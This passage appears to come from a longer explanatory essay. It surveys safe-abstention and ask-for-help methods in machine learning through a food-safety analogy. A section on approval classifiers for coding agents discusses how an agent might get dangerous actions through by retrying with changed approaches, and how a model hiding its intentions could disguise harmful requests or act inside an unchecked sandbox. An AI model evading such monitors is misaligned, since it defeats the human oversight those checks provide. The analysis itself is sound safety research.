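(loss in safety from using the action for x′ at x) ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

The agent learns a policy from the mentor's answers, using a standard method that gives less weight to policies that disagreed with the mentor. It asks the mentor for help at random times, and also whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take.

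Suppose the agent wants to serve a burrito, and the most similar burrito that the cook chose to serve was half a degree warmer. If each degree changes the chance of a catastrophe by at most 0.1 percentage points, serving the new one is at most 0.05 percentage points riskier than following the cook's choice. The distance test limits the harm from each mistake, while the learning method limits how many mistakes there are. Plaut and colleagues prove that the total extra risk and the share of inputs on which the agent asks both go to zero over time.

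However, this could take an extremely long time with many features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the share of questions falls as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of features. Halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as many decisions with two features and about four trillion times as many with ten. An agent might do much better than the bound in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

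The agent also needs a set of possible policies that is not too complex and includes the mentor's policy. For some of these sets, the inputs must be somewhat random rather than fully controlled by an adversary. The mentor's choice must also depend only on what the agent records. This assumption fails if a cook rejects a burrito because it smells of detergent that the sensors miss, and the agent might then apply the cook's answer about a clean burrito to a contaminated one.

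*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions permanently change their environment. The agent must also earn high rewards, so it can't stay safe by doing nothing.

### Bounding the probability of harm

A kitchen could calculate the average risk of a burrito over several theories, weighted by their probabilities. But if the true theory is an unlikely one, the average may be far too low. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, instead use the highest risk under any theory that is still plausible. Here is an invented example:

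| Theory | Current probability | Risk that this burrito is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 0.01% |
| B | 9% | 0.1% |
| C | 1% | 20% |

The average risk is about 0.2%. The method goes through the theories from most to least probable and counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total so far, including its own. If α is 5%, the method keeps A and B and estimates the risk at 0.1%. If α is 0.5%, it also keeps C and estimates the risk at 20%. A kitchen with a risk limit of 1% would therefore accept the burrito when α is 5% and refuse it when α is 0.5%.

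Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the plausible set always contains the true theory if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

The highest risk in the set is then at least as high as the true risk, even if earlier decisions influence the data. If the true theory has a prior of 10%, 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.5%, so the kitchen in the example would have to refuse the burrito.

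One experiment tested the method on a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with uncertain rewards. To represent a conflict between profit and safety, the game "explodes" and ends if a reward is too high. With a very small α, the agent rarely caused an explosion but rejected almost every action. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and often caused explosions. At intermediate values, the method performed about as well as using the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem gives a guarantee that using the average risk doesn't, but in this experiment the guarantee required so much caution that the agent achieved little.

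Even perfect risk estimates don't help if the limit for each action is too loose. The agent still often caused explosions when it used the true theory with a limit of 10%. Twenty-five actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

The method also depends on how the system learns about harm. The theories "the burrito made someone ill" and "the records show that the burrito made someone ill" fit the data equally well until the records are wrong. A system that considers both theories can avoid tampering with the records even once, provided the first theory counts tampering as harmful. Bengio and colleagues list several other unsolved problems, including how to limit excessive caution and how to keep the agent from finding loopholes in a learned risk estimate.

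### Stopping when a rival explanation disagrees

SeqRejectron, from May 2026, extends Rejectron to systems that take many steps in a row. *Learning When to Stop* describes a learner that has recordings of an expert's situations and actions in one environment, but recordings of only the expert's situations in a new one.

Suppose a cook always takes chicken off the grill when a timer rings, and the chicken has always reached 74 °C by then. A robot could explain the cook's behaviour with the rule "remove the chicken when the timer rings" or "remove it at 74 °C". In a new kitchen with a weaker grill, the timer rings when the chicken is only at 65 °C. The rules now conflict, so the robot should stop and let the cook take over.

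SeqRejectron works as follows:

1. Find the policies that match all of the expert's recorded actions, and choose one to follow.
2. From the others, choose a small set of validators. On nearly all recordings from the new environment, the validators should disagree with the chosen policy at least as early as any other matching policy would.
3. Follow the chosen policy until a validator disagrees, then stop or hand over to the expert.

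Because the expert's own policy is one of the matching policies, in most runs the learner stops before it takes an action that the expert would not. The number of validators does not have to increase with the length of the task. For policies that involve chance, the method adds up small differences between the policies and stops when the total exceeds a limit.

The theoretical guarantee can require a lot of data. With a million possible policies and 95% confidence, about 2.1 million recordings from each environment are enough to keep two quantities below 10%. These are the share of runs in the original environment that stop early, and the extra cost in the new one relative to the highest possible cost. In the experiments, a simplified version needed only 30 labelled demonstrations. This table shows how much of the gap between the unaided learner and the expert it closed by handing over control:

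| Task | Change in the new environment | Gap closed | Runs handed over in the original environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motors at 40% of normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

Choosing validators carefully made a clear difference only on Pendulum. On the other tasks, randomly selected policies or a simple vote did about as well. Whether the policies could disagree at all mattered more. On BipedalWalker, validators trained to disagree in the new environment closed 51% of the gap, compared with 16% for those trained only to copy the expert.

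Disagreement can also come too late. When the researchers shoved the walking robot once at the start of a run, the method closed none of the gap, because the later situations looked familiar. In one version of Space Invaders, a late handover led to worse results than no handover. The method also assumes that an expert can take over at any time without penalty, and it doesn't limit how often the learner stops in the new environment. After a large change, the learner may stop in nearly every run.

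### Approving a coding agent's actions

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to approve actions in place of a person. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit them within the project without a check. The classifier, a language model, judges most other actions, such as running commands or sending data to a website. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

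The classifier combines the two policies from the kitchen example. It has a list of more than twenty kinds of action to block, but it also treats whatever the agent decides on its own as unauthorised unless the user has permitted it. A quick filter first judges each action, and a slower second stage reviews only the actions that the filter would block. Anthropic reports these error rates:

| | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
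| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless actions blocked, from a sample of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data allowed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents most needless interruptions but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions as the filter alone. If errors were independent, a plan with 50 harmless actions would pass without a block 82% of the time with both stages, but only about 1% with just the filter. The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the failures Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

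When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system refers the decision to a person, or shuts down if nobody is available. Because the agent can try again, a needless block does little harm, but the agent also gets more chances to have a dangerous action approved. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of three would pass 43% of the time. Repeated attempts are probably not independent, since the same classifier judges similar actions, but an agent that changed its approach each time could still benefit from retrying.

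Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users in August 2026. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. That supports replacing a tired or inattentive reviewer with a classifier, but a careful reviewer might do better than the classifier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

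OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar system. It checks only actions that would leave a restricted area of the computer called a sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that the system blocked 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent went too far, and that it stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than manual review. They warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or do something harmful inside the sandbox, where the system would not check it.

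## Widening the accepted region after deployment

A kitchen that withholds too many safe burritos can loosen its threshold, which accepts more unsafe ones, or it can learn from the burritos it withholds. In the earlier example, the smallest rectangle around five safe burritos ran from 64 to 74 °C and from 280 to 340 g, so it excluded a burrito at 62 °C and 300 g. If a laboratory finds that burrito safe, the lower temperature limit drops to 62 °C. The rectangle then accepts a burrito at 62 °C and 340 g, which nobody has tested. Accepting it is justified only if the true concept is a rectangle.

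### Knowing what it knows

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined a kind of learning for systems whose choices affect which data they see. At each step, the learner receives an input, which an adversary may have chosen, and either labels it or answers "I don't know". A single wrong label counts as failure. When the learner answers "I don't know", it receives the true label, but the number of these answers must stay below a fixed limit.

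The simplest general method keeps a list of the hypotheses that fit all the labels so far. It answers when they all agree, so it never errs if the true rule is on the list. When they disagree, it requests the correct label, which removes at least one hypothesis. With 1,000 hypotheses, it may request up to 999 labels. A learner that always answers by majority vote over the same hypotheses makes at most nine mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of those remaining.

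The number of questions depends on the order of the inputs. Suppose burritos stay safe for some whole number of minutes between 1 and 1,000. If the kitchen receives safe burritos aged two minutes, three minutes, four minutes and so on, each test rules out only one hypothesis. A kitchen that could choose what to test would start with a burrito about 500 minutes old and find the limit in ten tests. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* discusses this approach, called active learning, as a way to learn a concept without making mistakes along the way. Active learning works badly when no question splits the hypotheses evenly, as in the earlier case of the 100 recipes.

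A learner's abstentions also show where it needs more data. In an example from Li, Littman and Walsh, an agent looks for the cheapest of three routes, whose costs depend on unknown weights. After taking the middle route, which costs 13, an ordinary learner fits plausible weights and estimates that the other two cost 14 each. It then takes the middle route forever, although the top one costs only 12. A learner that tracks which costs its data determine can work out that the bottom route costs exactly 14 and that the top route's cost is still undetermined, so it tries the top route next. Uncertain cases should be tested where mistakes do no harm, so the kitchen should send its unknown burritos to a laboratory instead of trying them on customers.

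Learning without ever making a mistake can take a very large number of questions. Suppose a burrito is safe only if it meets every condition on an unknown list, drawn from n yes-or-no features. A learner that guesses "unsafe" when it is uncertain makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that may never make a mistake can need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions. For 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million questions. Random variation adds further tests. If a recipe is only sometimes unsafe, estimating its risk to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes at most about 18,400 tests.

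### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, showed that a learner needs far fewer questions if it may make a few mistakes. With N hypotheses and k mistakes allowed, the number of questions is at most

(k + 1)·N^(1/(k + 1))

For 1,000 hypotheses, this gives:

| Mistakes allowed | Questions at most |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 999 |
| 1 | 63 |
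| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 9 | 0, by majority vote |

With one mistake allowed, the learner asks whenever at least 32 hypotheses disagree with the majority, and otherwise follows the majority. Each question removes at least 32 hypotheses, so the learner asks at most 31 times before its first mistake. A mistake leaves at most 31 hypotheses, after which the learner asks whenever those disagree. A refined version needs only about 45 questions in total.

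The single mistake might still be serving a poisoned burrito. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* points out that a limit on the number of errors does not determine when they happen, so one could occur on a pivotal decision. The table also counts discarding a safe burrito and serving an unsafe one as equal errors.

In the kitchen example, one of the methods that Sayedi and colleagues propose happens to make only the less harmful kind of mistake, rejecting a safe burrito. Suppose there are 40 new ingredients, some of them toxic, and a burrito is unsafe if it contains any toxic one. The kitchen accepts burritos whose ingredients are all known to be harmless and rejects those with a known toxic one. Otherwise, it asks whether the burrito is safe if exactly one ingredient is unknown, and rejects the burrito if two or more are.

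The method's only mistakes are safe burritos that it rejects, and each one shows that at least two more ingredients are safe. If it makes M such mistakes, it uses at most 40 − 2M questions. It never accepts an unsafe burrito, as long as the ingredient list is complete and no harmless ingredients become toxic in combination. But someone has to test the rejected burritos too, because in this model the learner receives the true label after every answer.

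### Ordinary orders mixed with hostile ones

The guarantees so far hold for inputs in any order, but an adversary can force a great many questions. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* introduced a milder setting. Some of the T inputs are random draws from a fixed distribution, and an adversary inserts as many others as it likes. The learner never finds out which are which. Mistakes count against it on every input, but abstentions count only on the random draws.

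In February 2026, Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, presented AbstainBoost, an algorithm for learners that do not know the ordinary distribution in advance. If the adversary fixes its inputs beforehand and the true rule is in a class of VC dimension d, then apart from constants

mistakes ≤ T^(3α)

wrongful abstentions ≤ d²·(log T)^(5/3)·T^(1−α)

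The designer chooses α between 0 and 1/3. At α = 1/4, both numbers grow roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the error rate takes about 16 times as many inputs. AbstainBoost combines many simple learners, each built on a different assumption about which past inputs were ordinary. One of these assumptions is correct, and the algorithm does nearly as well as the learner built on it. There are far too many learners to run in practice, so the result mainly shows that such learning is possible.

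Yu and Blanchard also proved that some trade-off is unavoidable. Even for a class of VC dimension 1, an adversary can force an average of either T^α/32 mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 wrongful abstentions over T examples, for any α from 0 to 1. For a million burritos and α = 1/2, this means about 31 mistakes or 500 wrongful abstentions. At α = 0, a learner that keeps its expected number of mistakes below 1/32 may have to abstain on 500,000 ordinary burritos. Edelman and Goel had already proved the α = 1/2 case in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026).

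*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) closed the gap for adversaries that fix their inputs in advance. Its algorithm makes on the order of T^α mistakes and d·T^(1−α) wrongful abstentions, and the paper proves that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The algorithm calculates how much ambiguity would remain after each possible label. It abstains if both labels would leave more than three quarters of the current amount, and otherwise predicts the label that would leave more. Each mistake therefore removes at least a quarter of the ambiguity.

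A learner that knows the ordinary distribution does much better. For a million burritos and the two-feature rectangles, where d is 4, Blanchard and colleagues guarantee at most 192 mistakes and an average of at most two wrongful abstentions. This suggests that a kitchen should keep trustworthy records of its ordinary orders, though 192 mistakes is still a lot if any of them could be a poisoning.

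Both groups also studied what happens when the learner sees a label only if it answers. A kitchen that throws away the burritos it withholds is in this position, because it gets feedback only on the ones it serves. In this setting, AbstainBoost has its simple learners guess some of the missing labels too. Its guarantee keeps the same powers of T but has a worse dependence on d. The newer algorithm's guarantee is essentially unchanged. These results are encouraging, but a kitchen that learned this way would discover its unsafe burritos by serving them. Sending withheld burritos to a laboratory costs more but puts no customers at risk.

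These results assume that some hypothesis is exactly right. Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, drops this assumption and allows arbitrary labels. The method uses brackets, which are pairs of rules where the broader rule accepts everything the narrower one does. A bracket answers where its two rules agree and abstains where they differ. The algorithm picks brackets at random, favouring those that have made fewer mistakes. For suitable classes, over T examples, it can limit both its wrongful abstentions and the mistakes it makes beyond those of the best single hypothesis to roughly T^(2/3). This guarantee helps little if the best hypothesis makes many mistakes, which is also true of the earlier method that matches the best hypothesis.

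### Experts who confirm part of a case

A cook could answer one question about a burrito, such as whether the chicken is cooked through, instead of judging the whole burrito. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) describes classifiers that can use this kind of partial answer. One part estimates the probability of each of several recognisable features, called concepts, and another predicts the label from those features. In one example, the classifier gives a skin lesion a 62% chance of being melanoma and abstains because it needs 90% to answer. An expert then confirms that the lesion has dots and irregular blood vessels, and the classifier can answer.

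To save the experts' time, the system ranks the features by how much confirming each one should change the prediction:

gain = q·(1 − q)·(prediction if present − prediction if absent)²

Here q is the estimated probability that the feature is present. Suppose the chicken is 60% likely to be cooked through, and the burrito is 99% likely to be safe if the chicken is cooked through and 5% likely if it isn't. The gain from asking about the chicken is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.94², or 0.21. If a torn tortilla changes the estimated probability that the burrito is safe by only two percentage points, the gain from asking about it is at most 0.0001.

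The table shows the share of cases each system answered when it required 95% confidence and had a confirmation budget of 20%:

| Task | Ordinary version, no confirmation | Ordinary version, random confirmation | Safeguard, targeted confirmation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising flycatchers | 26.9% | 46.2% | 84.6% |
| Recognising warblers | 17.3% | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Melanoma | 0% | 8.6% | 52.9% |
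| Skin cancer | 0% | 6.1% | 0% |

Besides targeting, another improvement is that the safeguard takes each feature's uncertainty into account. On flycatchers, it answered 63.5% of cases with random confirmation and none without confirmation. The flycatcher percentages are all multiples of 1/52, so the test set was probably small. On skin cancer, the safeguard answered no cases at 95% confidence and 39% of cases at 90%.

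The method assumes that the label depends only on the listed features and that experts always recognise them correctly. Joren and colleagues acknowledge that the features may omit relevant information. For example, if a burrito contains detergent and no feature covers contamination, a cook who truthfully confirms that the chicken is cooked could cause the classifier to accept a burrito on which it had correctly abstained.

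### Could a classifier teach itself?

It would be cheaper to let the classifier label new burritos and then train on its own labels. A thought experiment from AI alignment suggests that if this were perfectly safe, it would achieve too much. It considers a method that learns from easy cases, which people can label perfectly, and produces a classifier for harder ones. For example, the method might look inside a translation network for a signal that a Hungarian essay is about astrology, using essays with a child's vocabulary as its easy cases. The argument has four premises:

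1. Every case has a true answer, yes or no.
2. If the training labels are correct, the classifier never wrongly says yes, though it may wrongly say no.
3. The classifier says yes to at least one case outside the easy set.
4. The method can do the same again with any larger set of correctly labelled cases, until there are none left to add.

The second premise implies that the new "yes" is correct, so the trainers can add that case to the training set without introducing an error. The fourth implies that they can repeat the process, which ends only when the classifier answers every case correctly. A finite set of easy labels would then determine the right answer even in cases like the mirror-imaged dog, where it depends on what people want.

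The researchers who proposed the argument found this implausible, because the easy labels seem to contain no such information about people's values. They suspected that no automatic method can satisfy both the second and third premises using easy cases alone, but they found no formal reason why one couldn't. They also did not show that repeated widening would reach its end point.

Several readers objected that a classifier cannot create information by labelling its own data. An ideal reasoner would already have drawn every conclusion the original labels support, so it would learn nothing from them. The researchers agreed and said they had not meant the process as a practical proposal. But they added that nobody knows how much the original labels imply. The repeated rounds of labelling might be steps in one long calculation that works this out.

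The readers' objection is right for unanimous prediction. Adding an accepted burrito to the training set as a positive eliminates no hypotheses, because all the remaining hypotheses already accept it. The next classifier is therefore identical, and the process stops after one round. The smallest rectangle doesn't change either, because every burrito it accepts is already inside the rectangle. A classifier that keeps widening its accepted region by training on its own labels must rely on a further assumption about how the concept extends.

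That assumption can be wrong. Suppose a kitchen has only positive examples, accepts any burrito within 1 °C of any example, and adds every burrito it accepts to the examples. If its coldest example is at 64 °C, the first round accepts burritos down to 63 °C and the nineteenth accepts them down to 45 °C, without any new tests. Each round lowers the limit by only 1 °C, but the chicken in a 45 °C burrito may be raw.

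Another objection is that the accepted region could keep widening without ever reaching the important cases. If the first round lowers the limit by 1 °C and each later round lowers it by half as much as the one before, the limit never drops by more than 2 °C in total. One reader described a classifier for short essays that ignores a space at the end. Each round, it could accept essays with one more trailing space than before, and it would never learn to judge a difficult essay. The researchers conceded that they might need a stronger third premise, such as a guarantee to solve a certain share of the remaining cases.

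The process might also stop at a natural limit, when it has covered everything that clearly follows from the examples. The researchers replied that a system has to know people's values to recognise that limit. This is good reason to doubt that a classifier could stop in exactly the right place, but a conservative one doesn't need to, because it can stop early.

Some readers denied the first premise, as in the earlier exchange about the disassembled diamond. If the classifier treats cases without a true answer like negatives, the process can end with many cases still unlabelled.

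The second premise is also too strong for any real classifier to satisfy. One reader imagined a machine with 20 switches, which has about a million states, half of them safe. A classifier that wrongly accepts one state in 1,024 would add about 512 wrong labels while working through the safe half. The researchers suggested accepting a case only if several classifiers agree, each using a different kind of sensor. This helps if their errors are independent, but classifiers trained on the same labels may well make the same mistakes.

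### Which acceptances can become training labels

Developers often train classifiers on their own confident predictions, a method called self-training. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) tested it on photographs of the sky, keeping only the model's labels with at least 95% confidence. Between 94.6% and 97.7% of these labels were correct, depending on how many images people had labelled first. But they mostly belonged to images that the model already classified confidently, so they added little information.

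Even these accuracies would be too low for a kitchen. Of 1,000 self-made "safe" labels, 23 to 54 would be wrong, and a rectangle fitted to all 1,000 would expand to include every mislabeled burrito.

*Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) also warns that a model's own labels can carry mistakes into later rounds and reinforce them. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) measured the accuracy of self-generated labels as models moved on to larger problems. With a filter, accuracy stayed above 96% in every round on two tasks. Without it, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 89.5% on one task and from 38.0% to 3.2% on the other, addition.

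The kitchen should therefore treat acceptance as permission to serve a burrito, not as evidence that it was safe. An accepted burrito should become a positive training example only after a check that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as a laboratory test. The absence of complaints is weaker evidence, because a slow poison may not cause any for years. The kitchen should run most tests on withheld burritos on which the remaining hypotheses disagree, since labels for those burritos can widen the region. It should also test a random sample of accepted burritos to catch mistakes.

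If the kitchen does use unchecked labels, it should trust them less than the originals. A reader of the thought experiment suggested that confidence should drop as a classifier extends further from its original examples, and the researchers approved. If each round's labels are only 99% as certain as the previous round's, a kitchen that requires 95% certainty would have to stop after five rounds. The kitchen should also record where each label came from. If a laboratory test later turns out to be faulty, the kitchen can remove the labels that relied on it and withdraw any acceptances based on those labels.
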